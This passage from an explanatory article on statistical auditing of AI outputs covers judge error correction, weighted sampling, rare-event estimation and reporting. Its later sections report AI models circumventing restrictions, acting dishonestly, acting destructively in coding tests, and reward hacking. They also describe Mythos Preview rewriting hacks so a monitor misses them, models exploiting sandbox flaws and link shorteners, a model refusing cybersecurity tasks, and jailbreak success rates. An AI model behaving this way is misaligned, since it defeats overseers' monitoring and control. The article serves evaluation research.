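But the judge's error rates may change, and Li found that reusing them on a newer coding agent usually made the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Without correction, they put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting with one set of error rates for both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and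 21.8 points. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Correcting every agent's success rate with the same judge error rates left average errors as large as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

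Other methods use what the auditor knows about the judge to reduce error in the estimated failure rate. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best similar methods. Treating outputs separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The method adds a small bias but reduces random variation, so it helps most when human labels are scarce.

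If the auditor knows only ranges for the judge's error rates, the estimated failure rate is also a range, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains. In the running example, a false alarm rate between 4% and 6% and a recall between 80% and 95% would put the failure rate between zero and 2.4%.

An auditor may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, such as 2%. The test in *Noisy but Valid* converts that limit into the share of outputs the judge would flag at that failure rate, which is 6.7% for the judge in the running example. It then lowers this figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. If the auditor measured the judge's errors on 100 failures and 1,000 sound outputs, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system, the cutoff is about 5.5%. A system with 5.85% of its outputs flagged would therefore not pass. With 4,000 sound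 outputs, the cutoff rises to 6.0% and the same system passes.

Pinterest uses a language model as a judge to measure every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that the company normally reports this share without correcting for the judge's errors. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the judge's bias could be mistaken for a real change. When violations are rare, even a very low false alarm rate can reach a tenth of the measured share.

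All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if some labels are wrong, the auditor is measuring how well the judge agrees with people rather than how accurate it is. If readers in the running example recognised every failure but also rejected 1% of the sound outputs, they would estimate the failure rate at about 2%, twice the true rate.

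### How much text did AI write?

The same arithmetic works with signs much weaker than a judge's flag. Suppose a certain adjective appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of those written by AI. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a large collection, the share written by AI is

(1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 10%.

The word doesn't reliably show whether any one sentence is by AI. Only 36% of the sentences containing it are by AI, and 95% of the AI's sentences don't contain it. But with 100,000 independent sentences, the estimate that 10% are by AI has a margin of error of only about two percentage points.

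In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues studied peer reviews for AI conferences using the frequencies of many words. They estimated how often each word appears in human-written and AI-written reviews, then found the mixture of the two that best fitted the reviews submitted after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. Their estimates were more accurate than those from classifying each document and adding up the results, and took far less computation.

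In 2025 the group reported on more than 1.1 million scientific papers and estimated that the share of AI-modified text in computer science abstracts had reached about 22% by September 2024. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used a method that needs no samples of AI writing. They searched over 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common than earlier trends predicted, and estimated that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share could be higher because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of those words.

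These estimates go out of date as writing habits change. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta reported in 2025 that "delve" and several other words associated with ChatGPT became less common in papers soon after researchers drew attention to them. An old word list will understate the share if authors remove such words from AI-written text, and overstate it if people start using the words themselves.

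### Testing in groups

*Group testing* began as a way to screen many people's blood with fewer tests. A laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. The test is positive if at least one of those people is infected.

Finding 100 defective items among 10,000 this way takes at least 804 tests in the worst case, however the tests are chosen. Each test gives a yes or no, and there are so many possible sets of 100 items (a 242-digit number) that telling them apart takes at least 804 such answers.

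Estimating the number of defective items takes far fewer tests. Suppose 1% of items are defective and the tester draws 100 random groups of 70 items. A group contains no defective items with probability 0.99<sup>70</sup>, or about 49%. If 49 of the 100 groups test clean, the tester can solve (1 − rate)<sup>70</sup> = 0.49 and get a rate of about 1%, with a margin of roughly 0.3 percentage points. About half of the groups contain at least one defective item, but the tester doesn't know which items are defective.

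Groups of 70 work well here because the rate is about 1%. A tester who doesn't know the rate can search for a suitable group size among 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For 10,000 items there are only about 14 such sizes, so halving the remaining options each time takes about four steps, plus some repeats to guard against chance. *On Detecting Some Defective Items in Group Testing* (2023) proves that, for n items of which d are defective, the expected number of tests needed to estimate d to a given relative accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n/d.

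The exact number is harder to find, and *Optimal Randomized Group Testing Algorithm to Determine the Number of Defectives* (Bshouty, 2020) treats it as a separate problem. One approach is to divide the items into so many groups that two defective items are unlikely to share a group, then find how many groups test positive.

*Adaptive Group Testing Algorithms to Estimate the Number of Defectives* (2017) mentions studies that estimated how many mosquitoes carried yellow fever, and others that pooled people's samples to measure a rare disease without revealing who had it. An auditor could use the method on AI outputs only with a test that reliably detects one failure among 70. A text search for a forbidden web address could do that, but a language model given 70 long transcripts at once might not.

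### Can a rate condemn an individual?

An auditor who knows from a random sample that 96% of a set of outputs fail seems able to conclude that a particular unread output fails. Philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether such statistical evidence is enough for a verdict on an individual case.

The simplest example is a lottery. Someone with one of a million tickets has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but most people would say they don't know their ticket has lost until the result is out. Someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper does know, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a million. A high probability therefore doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge.

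In 1979 the legal scholar Charles Nesson imagined a prison yard with 25 identically dressed prisoners. A distant witness sees one of them hide in a shed while the other 24 kill a guard. The one who hid then rejoins the group, and nobody can tell who it was. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but most people think a court should not convict any of them on that basis.

L. Jonathan Cohen gave a hypothetical civil case in 1977. The organisers of a rodeo know that 1,000 people are in the seats and that only 499 paid. They issued no tickets, so they can't tell who paid. If a civil claim needs only a probability above 50%, they could sue any spectator and win, since the probability that the person didn't pay is 50.1%. They could even sue all 1,000 and collect from everyone, including the 499 who had paid.

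The philosopher Jonathan Adler described a factory inspector who knows that 999 in 1,000 widgets are sound, and so stamps every widget "OK" without looking at it. The inspector is right 99.9% of the time, possibly more often than a conscientious inspector at another factory, but hasn't done the job of checking each widget.

### Why the rate might not be enough

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a verdict needs *individualized evidence*, which has a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. In one of her examples, a cab has hit someone in a town where six in ten cabs belong to the Red Cab company. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the testimony, but it wouldn't explain why Red Cab owns most of the town's cabs. Thomson thought a causal connection gives a jury some assurance that a correct verdict isn't just luck.

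One difficulty for Thomson is that each attacker in Nesson's yard helped to cause the evidence. If one of them had stayed out, the witness would have seen 23 attackers instead of 24. A defender of Thomson can answer that the testimony would have been the same whichever prisoner had hidden, and the court has to decide whether the defendant was the one who hid. The defender also has to explain why courts should care about causes if the probability is the same without them.

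In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different condition, that evidence be *sensitive*, meaning that the court would probably not have had it if the defendant were innocent. A good witness's testimony that the defendant attacked the guard is sensitive, because the witness would probably not have given it if the defendant had been in the shed. The figures from the yard are not sensitive, because a prisoner who had hidden would have faced nearly the same evidence.

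They think sensitivity matters in court because punishment should give people an incentive to obey the law, not because courts should value sensitivity, or knowledge, for its own sake. If courts convicted on the figures alone, a prisoner deciding whether to join the attack would expect the same punishment either way.

Critics can reply that acquitting everyone also weakens the incentive, since prisoners would learn that they can escape punishment by attacking in a crowd. Sensitivity can also depend on facts that seem irrelevant to how good the evidence is. Suppose a witness clearly saw the defendant commit the crime, but the defendant's identical twin would have committed it if the defendant had stayed at home. The witness would then have given the same testimony even though the defendant was innocent, so the testimony isn't sensitive, even if the twin was nowhere near the yard.

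On Martin Smith's account, evidence gives a claim *normic support* if it would be abnormal for the evidence to be true and the claim false, and so would call for an explanation. If a witness names a prisoner who turns out to be innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as a lie or a mistaken identification. But nothing needs explaining if a lottery ticket wins, or if a prisoner picked from the yard turns out to be the innocent one, because one of the 25 had to be.

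On Smith's account, if the evidence supports each of several claims in this way, it supports all of them together. This avoids the conflict in the preface paradox, but the evidence can then support a long list of verdicts even when at least one of them is probably wrong. Weaker evidence can also count for more than stronger evidence, since testimony that is right 90% of the time may give normic support where a 96% statistic does not. DNA evidence is another hard case for the account, because courts convict on DNA matches even though a match with an innocent person might be pure coincidence.

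### The probabilists' replies

People who think legal proof is a matter of probability have several answers. David Kaye suggested in 1979 that the probability in Cohen's rodeo case isn't 50.1%. Organisers with a good claim could usually produce more evidence, such as a witness who saw the defendant climb the fence, so their failure to produce it counts against them. This answer works better for the rodeo than for the prison yard, because Nesson's story rules out any further evidence.

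Frederick Schauer and others deny that statistical evidence differs sharply from other evidence. A court trusts an eyewitness because people in similar conditions are usually right, so its trust also rests on a rate. Thomson's supporters can accept this and still insist that the witness's testimony depends on what the defendant did.

Probabilists can also defend convicting all 25 prisoners by counting the mistakes. Convicting them all punishes one innocent person, while acquitting them all frees 24 killers. Even William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would favour convicting them. 25 separate convictions, each with a 96% chance of being right, would also be expected to include one innocent person, and courts accept some risk of that in ordinary trials, though convicting the prisoners may seem worse because the court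 knows that one of them is innocent.

This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks defendants have a right to be judged on what they did, whatever the effect on the number of mistakes. Adler's inspector is an easier case for probabilists, because they can explain what is wrong without appealing to causes, sensitivity or normality. The factory already knew that one widget in 1,000 was defective, and stamping all of them leaves that rate unchanged. An inspector who looked at each widget and removed 90% of the defective ones would reduce the rate to about one in 10,000.

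## How should outputs be sampled when both questions matter?

An auditor with time to label 500 of the 10,000 outputs would find the most failures by choosing from the 585 that the judge flagged. Labeling 500 of those would turn up about 77 of the 100 failures, whereas a random sample of 500 from the whole set would contain only about five. But the flagged outputs would give a failure rate of 15%, which doesn't apply to the whole set. The random sample would give an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, with a margin of error of about 0.85 percentage points.

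Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches at OpenAI, which tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, while simulations based on a uniform random sample of conversations predicted it 92% of the time. However, the simulations' forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Because a uniform random sample can easily miss very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias.

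### Weighting an uneven sample

An auditor can make this correction by giving every output a known chance of selection. Suppose the auditor labels a random 200 of the 585 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 9,415 others, and finds 31 failures among the flagged outputs and one among the others. The raw failure rate of 32 out of 500, or 6.4%, is far too high because flagged outputs make up 40% of the sample but less than 6% of the set. The auditor therefore scales up each group's failure count separately.

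| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Failures found | Outputs per label | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 200 | 31 | 2.9 | 91 |
| Not flagged | 9,415 | 300 | 1 | 31.4 | 31 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 32 | | 122 |

The weighted estimate is 122 failures, or 1.2%. This is an example of the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

estimated count = the sum, over all failures found, of 1 / (chance of selection)

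An unflagged failure has about a 1 in 31 chance of selection. Most samples miss it, but when a sample includes it, the auditor counts it as 31 failures, so on average it counts once. The method works with any selection chances, as long as the auditor knows them and none is zero. A poor judge does not bias the estimate, because its flags affect only which outputs the auditor is likely to read.

The single unflagged failure in the sample contributes 31 of the estimated 122 failures. The estimate would have been 91 without it and 153 with a second one. The unflagged group accounts for 87% of the estimate's variance. The standard error is about 33, but this understates the uncertainty, because one failure in 300 sampled unflagged outputs is consistent with anything from one to about 170 failures among all the unflagged outputs.

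The judge missed only ten failures, so a sample of 300 unflagged outputs has a 28% chance of including any of them. In the other 72% of cases, the auditor would estimate about 90 failures in total, and the usual formula would give a margin of about 24 either way because it treats the unflagged group as if it were known to contain none. Finding no failures in a sample of 300 is still consistent with up to about 90 missed failures, so the auditor should report that bound as well.

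The uneven sample is still much better than a simple random sample of 500. Its standard error is about 21 failures instead of 43, and a simple random sample would need about 1,800 labels to be as precise. Labeling the uneven sample also identifies about 31 failures instead of five.

The auditor still doesn't know which of the unread outputs fail. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* distinguishes what the labels establish by themselves from what the sampling adds. The auditor knows from the labels alone that 32 outputs fail and 468 don't, so the number of failures could be anything from 32 to 9,532. The auditor can conclude that most of that range is very improbable only because the outputs were chosen at random within each group.

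An auditor can also add the results of an ordinary search, such as failures that users have already reported. The auditor puts these in their own group, gives each a weight of one, and samples from the rest. This has to happen before the sample is drawn, because an auditor who finds a failure in the sample and then adds others like it no longer knows each output's chance of selection.

### Unequal chances in daily use

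Pinterest's system for measuring views of rule-breaking content gives every item its own chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues explain that the chance normally rises with the number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. The score doesn't count as evidence that an item breaks a rule. A small constant added to the score keeps the chance above zero for every item, including new items that have no score yet. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimates become less precise but not biased.

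When weights are very uneven, one item can dominate the estimate. If Pinterest's measurements rise unexpectedly, its system relabels the same items and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to human experts. In the running example, the unflagged failure would be the one to recheck, because the estimate falls by a quarter if its label is wrong.

Pinterest also tracks the *effective sample size*, a standard measure of how much uneven weights reduce precision. By that measure, the 500 labels in the running example are equivalent to only 336 equally weighted ones. But they estimate the failure rate as precisely as 1,800 uniformly sampled labels would, because the auditor sampled most heavily where failures were common, which the measure doesn't take into account. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise teams to look at the number of violations found as well, and to favour risky items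 only as much as they need to.

Meta uses a simpler version for Facebook and Instagram. Its *Prevalence* (2025) explains that if people see violations more often in Groups than in the main feed, Meta samples views in Groups at a higher rate. For very rare violations, even this finds too few cases, so Meta publishes only an upper limit on their prevalence.

### Dividing the labels between groups

Neyman allocation, the best division of labels for estimating the total, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. If a share p of a group's outputs fail, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.36 for the flagged outputs and 0.033 for the others. Multiplying by the group sizes, 585 and 9,415, gives about 211 and 307, so the best division of 500 labels is 204 flagged and 296 unflagged, very close to the example's 200 and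 300.

| Flagged outputs read | Unflagged outputs read | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 471 | 5 | 41 |
| 200 | 300 | 31 | 21 |
| 400 | 100 | 62 | 31 |
| 450 | 50 | 69 | 44 |
| 500 | 0 | 77 | No valid estimate |

Sampling more flagged outputs serves both aims up to a point. Increasing the number from 29 to 200 finds more failures and makes the estimate more precise. Beyond 200, finding more failures makes the estimate less precise. An auditor who mainly wants examples to fix might sample 400 flagged outputs and 100 unflagged ones, which doubles the number of failures found and still gives a better estimate than a simple random sample.

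*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting fewer human labels where the automatic judge is most reliable, which is good advice when the groups are similar in size. In the running example, the judge is right about 99.9% of the outputs it doesn't flag, but this group still needs about 60% of the labels because it is 16 times larger than the flagged group.

Neyman's rule depends on failure rates that the auditor doesn't know yet. Small errors in guessing those rates do little harm here. An auditor who guessed that the judge had missed one failure instead of ten would read 343 flagged outputs and 157 others, and the standard error would rise only from 21 to 25. But a judge that is confidently wrong can lead the auditor to a much worse split between flagged and other outputs.

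*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data that people had already labelled in full. For each of 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, the researchers sorted 1,000 answers into ten groups by an automatic score. They then used the score to predict which groups would vary most, and gave those groups more labels. Compared with dividing the labels in proportion to group size, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%. For one of the other six, it raised the error by 71.7%. The automatic scores for that system's top group indicated that the answers were almost certainly supported by their evidence, so the group received five labels instead of 25. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported.

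Making the judge's stated probabilities less extreme before dividing the labels reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, while making them more extreme increased it in 26. An auditor who uses a judge's confidence to divide the labels should therefore treat that confidence as lower than stated.

Liu and colleagues recommend, as a default, grouping outputs by score and labeling each group in proportion to its size. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without the score groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. Using the scores again to adjust the estimate would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible linear adjustment. This default suits outcomes that vary a lot in every group, such as which of two answers people prefer, but it wastes labels when failures are rare and mostly flagged. In the running example, it means reading 29 flagged outputs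 and 471 others, which is hardly better than ignoring the flags.

An auditor could instead label a small pilot sample first and use the results to divide the remaining labels. This helped in some tests, but the pilot results affect both where the later labels go and how much weight the pilot labels get. When Liu and colleagues pooled all the labels for the question-answering systems, intervals that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

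### Audits that change course

Many audits have no sampling plan at all. A tester tries a few cases, sees where the system struggles, tries more cases like those, and stops after 10 to 50. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such an audit can prove. Their method concerns groups of inputs, such as chemistry questions, and whether the system's accuracy on any sizeable group falls below a set threshold. In their experiments a sizeable group is one that makes up at least 5% of inputs. They set two hypotheses against each other:

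- The model's hypothesis is that no sizeable group falls below the threshold.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will lead, within a set budget, to groups below the threshold and stay with them.

The audit tries to reject one or the other, using a method called *testing by betting*. The auditor starts with one pretend dollar and bets on each result before seeing it. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the system's accuracy on a chosen group is only 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. If the true accuracy is 85%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, because

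0.15 × (0.40/0.15) + 0.85 × (0.60/0.85) = 1.

If the accuracy is higher than 85%, the auditor loses money on average. So if the hypothesis is true, the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however they choose groups or decide when to stop. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis only after reaching $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true. An ordinary significance test doesn't limit this error when results are checked repeatedly, because someone who checks the p-value after every result and keeps going will eventually get a "significant" one by chance.

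Twenty observations can be enough to prove that a weakness exists. With the bet above, eight wrong answers in 20 would turn $1 into about $39, while seven would give only about $10. In a simulation with science questions, Zhou and colleagues made a system worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove that it existed with 15 to 25 observations, but auditors who had to find it needed more.

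The result shows only that some sizeable group falls below the threshold, not how far below or how the system performs overall. The auditor looked for hard cases, and nobody knows what chance each case had of being selected, so the results can't be weighted to estimate average performance. Overall performance may even be above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold, but only 58% of the time in its worst category.

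A system passes the audit when the auditor's hypothesis is rejected, which means the auditor's strategy didn't settle on a weak group. That may be the auditor's fault. In the simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed when the auditor used a fixed plan that was poor at finding it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows there are no weak groups only if the strategy is certain to find one eventually if one exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the auditor has used up the budget. If the tester invents cases instead of drawing them from real use, a pass applies only to the kinds of case the tester thought of.

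### When failures are very rare

A weighted sample of a few hundred outputs is of little use if only one output in 100,000 fails. To estimate a rate p with a standard error ε, an auditor needs about p/ε² random trials when p is small. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give the example of a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a standard error of 1 in a million:

0.00001 / 0.000001² = 10,000,000.

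Ten million trials would produce about 100 failures. People would need nearly 1.7 million hours to check every trial at ten minutes each, so a program has to do the checking, and its false alarm rate must be far below 1 in 100,000.

Kim, Gu and colleagues avoid that problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to make about 100,000 versions and found that failures clustered. On one problem, 82% of the mistakes made by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method starts with random versions, shifts the sampling towards the values that cause failures, and repeats this ten times. It then weights each result to correct for the shift. Some versions still come from uniform sampling, so that no failure can have an enormous weight.

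In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling for the same precision. For most combinations of model and problem, the reduction was less than tenfold, and for a few there was none. The method works only if failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input. Each result was a majority vote over several answers, which removes most one-off mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues expect a smaller reduction without the vote. When the method works, a developer learns both how often the model fails and which inputs to fix.

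Other researchers send the same prompt many times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater drew 100 answers to each prompt in a set about safety and security. The failure rate was 5.5% at the least random setting and 7.6% at the most random. Broadwater treated the answers as independent when calculating these figures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), also by Broadwater, warns that the margins of error may be too narrow if the answers are not independent.

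Sampling the same prompts repeatedly also does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose an auditor draws 100 answers to each of 90 prompts, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5. The 9,000 answers give an estimate of the failure rate across all prompts of that kind that is only about as precise as one from 178 answers to separate prompts. Repeated sampling is better for finding which prompts sometimes cause failures.

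In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many attempts even rare false alarms matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests that the model always answered safely.

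To reduce the number of attempts, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched the results of plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An auditor needs access to both models' probabilities to use it. The harmful answers come from the altered model, so they show what the original could produce but aren't failures it did produce.

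*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, a few answers can have extremely large weights and make the estimate useless, even though the sample contains plenty of failures. The single unflagged failure causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and devotes more of its samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

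These methods still have to observe or provoke the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict failures that haven't happened yet. It measures each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which may be tiny, and extrapolates how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

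Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their tests of the most dangerous query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The researchers assume that the pattern continues beyond the queries tested and that real users send the same mix of queries. Each forecast also uses only the ten most dangerous test queries, so a different set of 900 could change it noticeably.

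## What should an evaluation report claim about each?

People in several older fields report both individual cases and totals, and they have learned to keep the two apart. Under the international auditing standard ISA 450, a *factual misstatement* is an error in a company's accounts about which there is no doubt. A *projected misstatement* is the auditor's best estimate of the errors in a whole set of entries, based on a sample. (A third category covers management judgments that the auditor finds unreasonable.)

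Suppose an auditor checks a random 500 of a company's 10,000 invoices and finds five overcharges totaling $2,000. The projected total is 20 times that, or $40,000, so $38,000 of it comes from invoices nobody has identified. The company can correct the five invoices immediately but would have to search for the others. The weighted sample in the running example divides the same way, into 32 confirmed failures and about 90 projected ones.

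The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects and warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Many cases go unreported, some reports are duplicates, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. The database also leaves out everyone who took the drug without side effects. A few well-documented reports of an unusual reaction can still justify investigating a drug.

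Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram separate "content actioned", the number of items the company removed or otherwise acted on, from "prevalence", the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In Meta's example, spammers post the same malicious link 10 million times. If Meta removes all the posts, content actioned rises by 10 million, even if hardly anyone saw them.

### Monitoring rates

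AI developers also publish both kinds of result, though it is not always obvious which is which. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises parts of Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In offline monitoring, Anthropic found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%.

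These limits cover only what the monitoring found. If it caught only half of the dishonest completions, the true rate could be almost twice the stated limit. The rates also look small because they are measured per completion, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one run. With 200 completions per run, if 0.01% of completions are dishonest, as many as 2% of runs could contain one.

The same summary reports that Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in coding tests. This doesn't conflict with the monitoring figures, because part of the record in the coding tests was written for the model in advance. The tests help compare models under pressure (Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40% to 48%), but they don't show how often either model does damage in ordinary work.

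Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives more detail on the errors of a different monitor, which Anthropic uses during training. Anthropic tested it on known *reward hacks*, which are ways for a model to score well in training without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue. Anthropic also describes the hacks the monitor missed, such as a wrong answer stated so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

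Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks that the monitor had reliably detected, to make them harder to spot. After a single rewrite, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to meet the threshold. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, the detection rate fell below the threshold for about 40% of the hacks.

An evaluation report can't use the 90% figure to correct a failure rate for missed cases. The figure is the share of tested hacks that the monitor would notice if they became a problem, but the correction requires the share of individual hacked runs that the monitor flags. A monitor could notice every hack on the list while flagging only a fraction of the runs that use each one. The test also provides little evidence about hacks that nobody has thought of.

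Before training, Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit. It found and fixed numerous problems this way, but says it has not measured how effective the check is and knows the check missed some. Saying this takes one sentence and keeps readers from assuming that the list of problems is complete.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated monitors had "found no examples" of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, which isolates a test from other systems. The claim covers recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, and Anthropic does not report the monitors' recall. The monitors did find errors in how some sandboxes were set up. Models had used these errors, but without compromising outside systems.

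Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems during a freeze that began in April. In some earlier cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the monitors' flags as false alarms, so even a reviewed list can omit real failures.

### Refusals in test transcripts

Some findings can be established without a judge. The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models had each tried 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In about 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, almost every message was a refusal. B4 mostly sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which B4 used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The Institute found this by checking the length of the transcripts and searching for the wording of the refusal, so anyone with the transcripts could repeat the check.

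The share of tasks that B4 solved was accurate for this test, but because B4 refused some tasks, the Institute could not tell whether the model would have solved more if it had tried.

To find subtler kinds of giving up, the Institute had GPT-4.1 label the models' messages one at a time. On ten unsolved tasks, three models said that they couldn't continue, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages. The Institute checked some of the labels, both positive and negative, and then treated all the labels as accurate. It acknowledges that statistical validation would have been better, and recommends that evaluators report such checks with their results. Even the number of labels checked and the number found wrong would give readers some idea of how often GPT-4.1 was wrong.

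### Lists of incidents

METR reports that 18 of its 44 incidents came from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's count may be high only because it publishes more detail, so the list can't be used to rank companies.

No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence in any of the 44 incidents, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That may well be true of these incidents, but an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to end up on the list, so the list is weak evidence that agents don't do this.

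METR sorted the incidents into broad severity levels and had Claude Opus 4.7 score them within each level. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself. AI judges tend to favour models like themselves, so it would be useful for a person to recheck those seven scores. METR publishes the rubric, prompts and scores needed to do this, but warns that many of the incidents are hard to grade because public information is limited. Even if a score is wrong about how serious an incident was, the incident still happened.

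Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions also starts from identified cases, which come from evaluations and the company's own use of Claude. They include using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic writes that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Readers can't infer from this how often such actions occur or whether any undiscovered cases were equally harmless.

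### When attack success rates can be compared

Many safety reports contain an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to provoke a harmful answer that a judge counted as successful. Companies and researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one method of attack works better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such comparisons are sound if they meet two conditions:

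- *Conceptual coherence*: the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- *Measurement validity*: each rate is a good estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure.

They liken a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer.

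Their main example is an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who tried two ways of getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. Huang's method, which varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words, succeeded on 89% of requests. A rival method, which adds a specially constructed string of text to the request, succeeded on 31%. But Huang's method drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and used another model to pick the most promising one, while the rival method got only one answer.

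So many attempts can make a huge difference. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 98%.

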